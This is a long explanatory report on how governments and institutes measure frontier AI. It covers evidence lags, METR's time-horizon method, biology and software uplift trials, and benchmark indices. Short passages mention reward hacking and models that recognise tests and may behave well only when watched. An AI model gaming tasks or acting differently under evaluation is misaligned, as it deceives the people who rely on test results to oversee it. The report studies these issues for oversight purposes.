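# How governments and scientific bodies try to keep up with AI: monitoring, evaluation institutes, testing before release and mandatory reporting

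## Why evidence about AI risks arrives late

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long stretches of computer work with little supervision. Their developers replace them every few weeks or months. Governments want to know whether these models could help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon, or could escape their operators' control. To find out, some governments have founded testing institutes, some require companies to file reports, and many have backed joint scientific assessments. This work takes time, and the models keep improving in the meantime.

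The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts that world leaders asked for in 2023, calls the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may entrench measures that do nothing or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

Regulating early and waiting for more evidence both have real drawbacks. Rules written early can become outdated. Compute thresholds, for example, attach legal duties to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. They looked like a reasonable proxy when training was the main source of progress, but developers then learned to get better results by using more computation while the model is answering, which a training threshold does not count. The drawback of waiting is harder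 to show in advance because it consists of harms that have not happened yet.

### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

The evidence dilemma is a problem only if early decisions are hard to undo. If bad rules were easy to repeal, a government could act at once and correct itself later. Collingridge (1980) built a theory around this point in *The social control of technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, society depends on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control.

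*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that a technology's effects only become evident as people put it into products, scale it up and embed it in economic life. The same wide use that reveals these effects also makes the technology expensive to control.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse or adjust, so that they keep some control over a technology once it is mature. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. His recommendations have had less influence than the dilemma itself. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) found that researchers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma more readily than they engage with the thinking behind it.

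AI fits the pattern unevenly, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded. By the time researchers understand a frontier model, it may also no longer be the version in use. Collingridge leaves out this complication. In his account, knowledge eventually catches up with the technology, though at a bad time to act on it.

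Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" for the fact that law changes more slowly than the technology it governs. In AI, according to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. This delay in deciding how to respond would be a problem even if everyone knew exactly what the models could do, so it is separate from the delay in learning about them.

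### Where the time goes

The evidence delay, or L, is the time from when a capability first appears to when a decision-maker has usable evidence about it. It has roughly six steps: building a test, getting access to the model, running the test, analysing the results, publishing them and deciding what to do.

METR, a US non-profit that measures the capabilities and risks of frontier models, is unusually open about the first five. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, relatively few were too hard for the latest models, and METR made adding harder ones a priority. From May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The warning stood until results on the harder tasks came out on 20 November,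 about ten months after the January expansion.

Evidence arrives late partly because people have to do the tasks used to test AI models by hand. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and uses their times to set the difficulty. A task meant to take a person forty hours therefore needs at least forty hours of paid work for each human attempt. AI has not yet removed this constraint. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

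Evidence about a new capability is delayed if a test for it has to be built first. An institute could in principle avoid this delay by building tests in advance, but it would have to guess correctly which capability will come next.

The second delay is in getting access to models, and for outsiders it can be the longest. Bengio and colleagues point out that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they sell. A capability may therefore exist for some time before anyone outside can look for it. Building a comparable model to study is impractical because development costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even with access, testers need time to prepare. For an unreleased model, METR has to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar interfaces. For an openly downloadable one, it has to find a hosting provider that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private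 tasks.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, although the test runs themselves should take about a day. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff first try the model on a small practice set, to choose the software that gives it tools and to remove spurious failures. They then launch six attempts at every task, about 1,000 runs in all. In practice, they have to restart when the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. Afterwards, several people check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the model gets its score by exploiting a flaw in the task. METR also lacks the capacity to test every model. After an update in May 2026, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

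Academic research moves more slowly, and three audits from 2026 estimate how far behind it is. The largest, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. It compared the models tested with the best model publicly available at the time of evaluation, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many test results. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap is widening by about four points a year. The exact size is uncertain because most papers do not give test dates, so the dates had to be estimated. Among the 746 papers that do give a date, the median gap is only 3.52 points. The gap exists before any publication delay begins, because many researchers start with an older model or a cheaper version of the best one.

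*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication. The average delay rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. For the median randomised trial, the delay was 21 months, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review).

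Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomised trials mostly to the choice of model, rather than to how long trials take. They found that 62% of the trials studied a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, the trials were no further behind than other studies. This finding is useful but probably weaker than it looks, partly because the comparison rests on 22 trials. A trial that starts with a current model and takes two years can also easily end up studying a discontinued one, so excluding such trials removes some of the delay the comparison is meant to detect.

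The smallest audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), covers 40 hand-picked records and finds that the newest model named was typically about nine months old at publication. It also points out that old evidence can still be good evidence about what it measured. The problem arises when a paper words its conclusion as a claim about what AI can do now. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts frame their findings as about "AI" in general.

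Then somebody has to decide what to do, which can take anywhere from days, when a company postpones a release, to years, when a parliament works on a statute. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies revisit their AI controls every three or six months, which would be fast for public administration.

Money can shorten only some of these delays. It buys machine time and more reviewers, which can speed up running tests and analysing results, and it can pay for many people to attempt the tasks at once while a test is being built. It cannot shorten a task that takes one person forty hours, or a trial's six-month follow-up. Access depends mostly on permission granted by contract or law, so more funding does not shorten the wait for an institute that lacks permission. A larger staff may help a legislature draft faster, but most of the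 time goes into negotiation between people who disagree.

### How far a capability moves in the meantime

If a measure of AI capability doubles every T months and evidence takes L months to arrive, the measure will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/T) by the time the evidence is available.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts METR's current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The table also shows a slower doubling time of seven months, close to METR's longer-run estimate of about 196 days.

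| Evidence delay (L) | Growth if T = 3.6 months | Growth if T = 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Eight months | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Twelve months | 10 | 3.3 |
| Twenty-one months | 57 | 8 |

METR's turnaround is two weeks when everything is in place, a delay that hardly matters. The model in the median medical trial, however, is 21 months old. The figure of 57 assumes that the current pace holds for nearly two years, so it should not be taken too literally.

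Because the delay L is in the exponent, halving it reduces the growth factor to its square root. Cutting the delay from twelve months to six reduces the factor from 10 to about 3.2, which is also the growth between two of Xavier's six-monthly reviews. Faster progress increases the factor even if the delay stays the same. An agency that takes twelve months to produce a finding was behind by a factor of 3.3 when the doubling time was seven months, and is behind by a factor of 10 at 3.6 months.

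*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. If that margin applies to the 3.6-month doubling time, the twelve-month factor is between 8 and 13. The time horizons themselves are much less certain, and one kind of systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This affects the formula less, because it uses only the doubling time. However, METR may have used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

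The calculation illustrates delay but does not measure risk, since a model that can handle tasks ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous. Risk might barely change over several doublings of task length and then jump when a model masters the one step that had been stopping attackers, or it might fall because safeguards improved. METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, so its doubling time is weak evidence of how quickly models are improving at other kinds of work, such as guiding a novice through laboratory procedures.

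### What a model can do, and what comes of it

A policymaker who asks for evidence about an AI model may want to know what the model can do, what it tends to do, what people achieve with it, or what harm has occurred. In general, each of these questions takes longer to answer than the one before.

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, often run with the model's safeguards switched off. It requires only the model, the tasks and a way to score the results. A competent team with a ready-made test can finish in weeks.

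Finding out what a model tends to do requires many more observations, because the worrying behaviours may be rare. By a standard statistical rule, testers need about 30,000 runs without misbehaviour to be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000. The runs also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaves as it would there, and this has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from deployment, so a clean record might only show that a model behaves well when it is being tested.

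The standard way to measure what people achieve with a model is an uplift trial, which compares how well participants do a task with and without AI help. Researchers have to write a protocol, get approval, recruit participants, wait for them to finish and then go through peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say a randomised trial usually takes one to two years from design to publication. Such trials are also scarce. Of 11,628 records on language models in the medical literature, 84 were randomised controlled trials.

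Evidence of actual harm usually takes the longest to arrive, because the model has to reach users, something has to go wrong, and someone has to notice the damage, connect it to the model and report it. A single dramatic incident can become public within days, but it takes years to establish how often a harm occurs and whether it would have happened without AI. For example, Bengio and colleagues call scams, fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content well documented, but find that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited.

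Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release test results to reliably predict how useful or risky a model is in the real world. (Bin Tareaf and colleagues use the same term for the age of the models that studies examine.) Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

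The gap can also make models look more capable than they are in practice. Kinniment and colleagues found public models with time horizons of up to 27 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's own agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. These figures are not directly comparable, because METR's longest horizons come from self-contained tasks with checkable answers, while OpenAI's figure comes from whatever tasks its researchers gave the agents. Still, the difference is large, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), a commentator's essay, argues from company data like this that METR's chart badly overstates both what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving.

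The first half of that criticism looks stronger than the second. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. The essay uses an 80% success rate instead and finds much slower growth from June to October. The 80% figure probably matters more to someone who needs dependable work, but 23% may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

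## Randomised trials whose models were replaced before the results came out

A test of a model on its own doesn't measure how well people perform when they use it. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. The latest models score 55% to 61% on it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Biology novices who used AI scored 28%. The novices may have had older models, but the gap suggests that people using a model often do worse than the model does by itself.

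An uplift trial measures how well people perform with a model's help. If researchers decide at random who gets the AI, the groups with and without it should be alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else. If the group with AI does better by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely reason. No other kind of study measures as directly how many more people could do something dangerous or useful because a model exists.

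An early example is the January 2024 trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Fifty biologists with PhDs and fifty students answered questions about creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet, but did no laboratory work. The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

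### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did require laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It gave 77 of them internet access and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had internet access only, with AI tools blocked on their devices.

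All participants received four hours of training in using language models. They then worked alone on five tasks, in 39 sessions over eight weeks. Together, the tasks model how a virus is made from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

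This result is weaker evidence of "no effect" than it sounds, because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The secondary results somewhat favour the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the team split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. In a statistical model fitted after the fact to the pooled tasks, the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74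 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not triple a novice's chances on a typical task, but it cannot rule out a smaller benefit.

### Eight months from first session to publication

Most of the work came before the first session. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), recalls that four people spent more than a year designing and piloting the tasks, getting approval from an ethics board and recruiting the participants. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. The author considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

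Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The team gave participants two of them as they were released, so the AI group's models changed partway through. More models followed before and soon after publication, as the release dates in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) and *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) show.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
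| 26 June 2025 | Trial starts with models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 |
| 7 August 2025 | Participants get GPT-5 |
| 18 August 2025 | Participants get Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 22 August 2025 | Last session |
| September 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 and Google releases Gemini 3 Flash |
| 18 February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish the results |
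| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 |
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |

### Developers who would not work without AI

Trials of software work can be quicker because they need no laboratory. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported METR's first such trial in July 2025, with data that ran to June. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided, with equal odds, whether they could use AI. It paid them $150 an hour.

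Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning 38%. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that the slowdown applies in other settings. These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had strict quality standards. Fewer than half of the developers had used the study's main AI coding tool before.

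Even this fast trial tested older models. The developers in it had mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, but by July Active Site's novices were using Claude 4 models, which were a generation newer.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task completion time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the true effect.

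More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, as the control condition required. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

The trial misses AI's effect on tasks that developers withhold. Suppose AI saves no time on half of a developer's tasks and 80% of the time on the other half. If the developer submits only the first half, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any single task had taken.

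Active Site had less trouble with its control group, because participants worked in its laboratory on the study's own laptops. Only four of the 76 people assigned to work without AI reported using it occasionally. But the team had to block even the AI summaries that search engines now show, and an internet without AI is less and less like the one people use.

A trial can avoid this problem by comparing a new model with an existing one. Before releasing its model Beam, the developer Reflection ran a small trial in which novices planned a hazardous biological procedure on paper with either Beam or the existing model Kimi K3 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). This comparison suits a decision about releasing one more model, since people already have the older one. But it is a poor way to track the total help available from AI, because each model in a long series could look only slightly more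 helpful than the last.

### Are the results obsolete on arrival?

METR believes that AI was probably speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, so the 19% slowdown in its trial is no longer a sensible estimate of the size of the effect for current tools.

The laboratory result is also out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants first chose their materials, a step they could do at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 reached the hands-on stage with materials and a method that could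 have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% under the original count. Bad advice from the models therefore caused some failures that might otherwise look like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, a repeat with current models could well find a larger effect.

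Findings from AISI, the UK government's testing institute, do not establish that Active Site's trial was out of date before publication. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported in December 2025 that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. AISI also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But writing a protocol is a different skill from carrying it out, and success with AI shows uplift only if people without it do worse. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells.

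Old trials are more useful for checking faster tests than for judging current models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), so they were roughly the ones that Active Site's participants had. Accuracy on computer tasks and success in the laboratory are different measures, but a fourfold gain in the first and an uncertain 1.4-fold gain in the second suggest that computer-based tests overstated the practical help from that generation of models. A single trial cannot show whether such tests overstate help from later models by as much, and the reanalysis gives some reason to expect the gap to shrink.

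METR's first trial also helps researchers interpret surveys. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with it. METR is suspicious of such claims because developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who know about that overestimate, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group in the survey. Without the trial, nobody would have a measurement of this bias, although its size may have changed since.

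The laboratory trial also showed that experts and forecasters had overestimated how many participants would succeed, with or without AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records before the results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. For the group without AI, it was 12%. The success rate of novices without AI had been disputed, and a new model release does not make the trial's measurement of it obsolete.

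After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was modest, and 30 of them did not change their estimates. If a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without it, they said, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. It is therefore fair to speak of a "false alarm" only for mid-2025 models. The correction also came after the leading companies had strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out the risk.

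### Getting results sooner

The trial team member writing for METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months and using benchmarks to cover the releases in between. Even on that schedule, if each trial took eight months from first session to publication, the newest results would always describe models between eight and fourteen months old. Publishing faster would also shorten the delay, since six of Active Site's eight months came after the last session.

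A standing trial would go further by continuously recruiting participants and giving them new models as companies release them. It would spread the cost of the laboratory, ethics approval and trained staff over many models. The author expects adding a model to be straightforward once participants are in place. That seems right about the cost, but dividing the same number of people among more models would weaken each comparison, and Active Site already had too few successes to compare two groups well.

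Repeated small trials run into this limit sooner. If 5% of novices can complete a set of tasks, there is about a 60% chance that nobody in a group of ten will succeed. The Beam trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result, and it did not test whether the plans would work. Reflection's laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage. Small trials would provide more information if researchers scored how far each person got, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps.

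For software, METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and fixed tasks that developers cannot withhold. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would deter even more of those who depend on AI. METR also expects that trials may become more expensive as working without AI takes relatively longer.

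Cheaper substitutes for trials avoid recruitment but have gaps. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, although a set of harder ones still distinguishes between models. Transcripts from old trials may be more useful because they contain the vague and mistaken questions that novices really ask, which testers can put to a new model within days. Testers still need a trial to learn what a novice would have done with a better answer.

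Standing trials would also need an institution to employ their staff. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab could host them, and it has £100 million of government money, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, so the trials would need protection from influence by the companies whose models they test.

Even a well-run series of trials would suit only some releases. The METR proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the trial would have to finish before release.

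## Tracking capabilities over time: METR's time-horizon measurements

Each of these trials measured a narrow range of models over a few months. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) had proposed that governments measure AI progress continuously, much as they track inflation. At the time, governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too ad hoc and too slow. Regular measurements would also show trends, such as AI tools for attacking computer systems improving faster than tools for defending them.

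They wanted governments to monitor both the AI systems already in use and the capabilities emerging from research. For systems in use, they pointed to a 2019 test by NIST, the US standards agency, as a model. It checked more than a hundred face recognition systems for differences in accuracy between demographic groups. For new capabilities, they suggested tracking benchmark scores, published papers, and the computation, data and money going into the field.

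Governments would set the objectives and keep the core data and tools, while universities and companies could do some of the work under contract. Officials could use the results to check whether products comply with regulation, decide which research to fund and get early warning of risks. For example, a surge in research on AI for cyberattacks might prompt more spending on defence. Under the proposal, governments would test only what any customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' internal information, a limit that matters more now than it did in 2021.

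Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not do this, companies would probably fund measurement that served their own commercial interests. But the best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit with about 30 staff. Philanthropists provide most of its funding, and it accepts free computing credits from the major AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes moving its tests to Inspect, open-source software developed by AISI, a government institute.

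### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. The calculation has six steps:

1. METR assembles tasks that a computer can score automatically. The January 2026 set had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
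2. Skilled people attempt the tasks. METR averages their successful times (using the geometric mean) to get the length of each task. If nobody has tried a task or nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates its length.
3. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
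5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
6. METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the slope gives the doubling time.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which can be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

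Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 1. The formula gives it an 80% chance on a two-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task, so its 80% horizon is two hours. Other models with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons:

| Slope (β) | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 98% | 8 hours | 4 hours |
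| 1 | 89% | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 0.5 | 74% | 8 hours | 30 minutes |

Real models show the same gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that the success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. If so, the 80% horizon would always be about a third of the 50% horizon. That ratio roughly fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's curve gave 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%.

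The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

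A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks close to its horizon, which was then a little over two hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one hour to 27

The next table gives the time horizons of selected leading models, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

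| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9 minutes) |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour (32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes (2 to 8 hours) |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes (3 to 12 hours) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
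| November 2026 | Best public models, on harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

When Kwa and colleagues published their paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that, if the trend continued and applied to real work, AI could automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

Progress has since been faster than the original seven-month trend, but how much faster depends on the starting date and the tasks. With the January 2026 tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The November figure from Kinniment and colleagues, 3.6 months or about 110 days, confirms that growth is much faster than the original trend. It does not show a further acceleration during 2026, and because the tasks changed, it is not good evidence of a slowdown either.

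### What happened when the tasks ran out

To measure a 12-hour horizon well, METR needs many tasks that take about that long and others that take much longer. In January it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and it had measured human times for only five of them. A model that passed most of the long tasks failed too few for METR to locate its limit. This problem, called saturation, is why METR could give only a minimum for Mythos Preview.

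The wide interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 hours to 66, shows how much information can be lost to saturation. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from the low end to the high end takes more than a year. METR could be confident that Opus 4.6 was a strong model, but could not tell whether it was ahead of the trend or behind it.

A handful of tasks could also change the result. When METR left out the tasks whose text was public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a few machine learning problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. METR suspects that the drop reflects the noise in an estimate based on so few tasks.

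Better results on very short tasks can lower a model's measured 50% horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, which it had not, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. If the test included more long tasks, results on those tasks would constrain the curve directly.

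Task lengths are also uncertain. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks it estimated to be longest, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction would reduce those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR had run out of hard enough tasks only at the 50% standard, and that it could have asked for 80% or 95% success and found plenty of room for improvement. The point is fair for 80%, which METR also reports. Much higher standards are harder to use, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

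### The price of harder tasks

Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. A government could easily afford that, but it would be a large expense for a 30-person non-profit. If task lengths have to keep up with the models, the cost of timing the same number of tasks doubles every time the horizon does.

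METR could rely more on researchers' estimates of task length, but this would introduce more error. *BRIDGE* (2026) explores another way to avoid new human studies, by predicting how long people would need for a task from how well AI models perform on it. This would be much cheaper, but it could weaken the time horizon's main attraction, which is that it compares AI with an independent human measure. If a kind of work is unusually easy or hard for AI compared with people, a prediction based on AI results could miss that difference.

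A measure without a pass mark would not have the same ceiling, because models could keep looking for improvements long after they would have passed an ordinary test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one such measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and a single contest is weak evidence about other work.

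### An index built from many benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a method that test designers also use to compare students who sat different exams. As Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability*, each model gets a capability value C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The expected score is a logistic function of α × (C − D), and Epoch finds the values that best fit all the scores together.

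For example, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty should score 27%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. The second model is three units more capable than the first. Because some models have taken more than one benchmark, Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test. It can also add a harder benchmark when an old one saturates, without starting a new series.

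Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154, but its interval of 151.5 to 158.4 overlapped heavily with GPT-5.2's. The index also ranks some models differently from METR. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both score about 150, but METR estimates that Opus 4.5's time horizon is 50% longer. This difference may be noise, since METR's intervals for the two models overlap, or Opus 4.5 may be relatively better at long software tasks.

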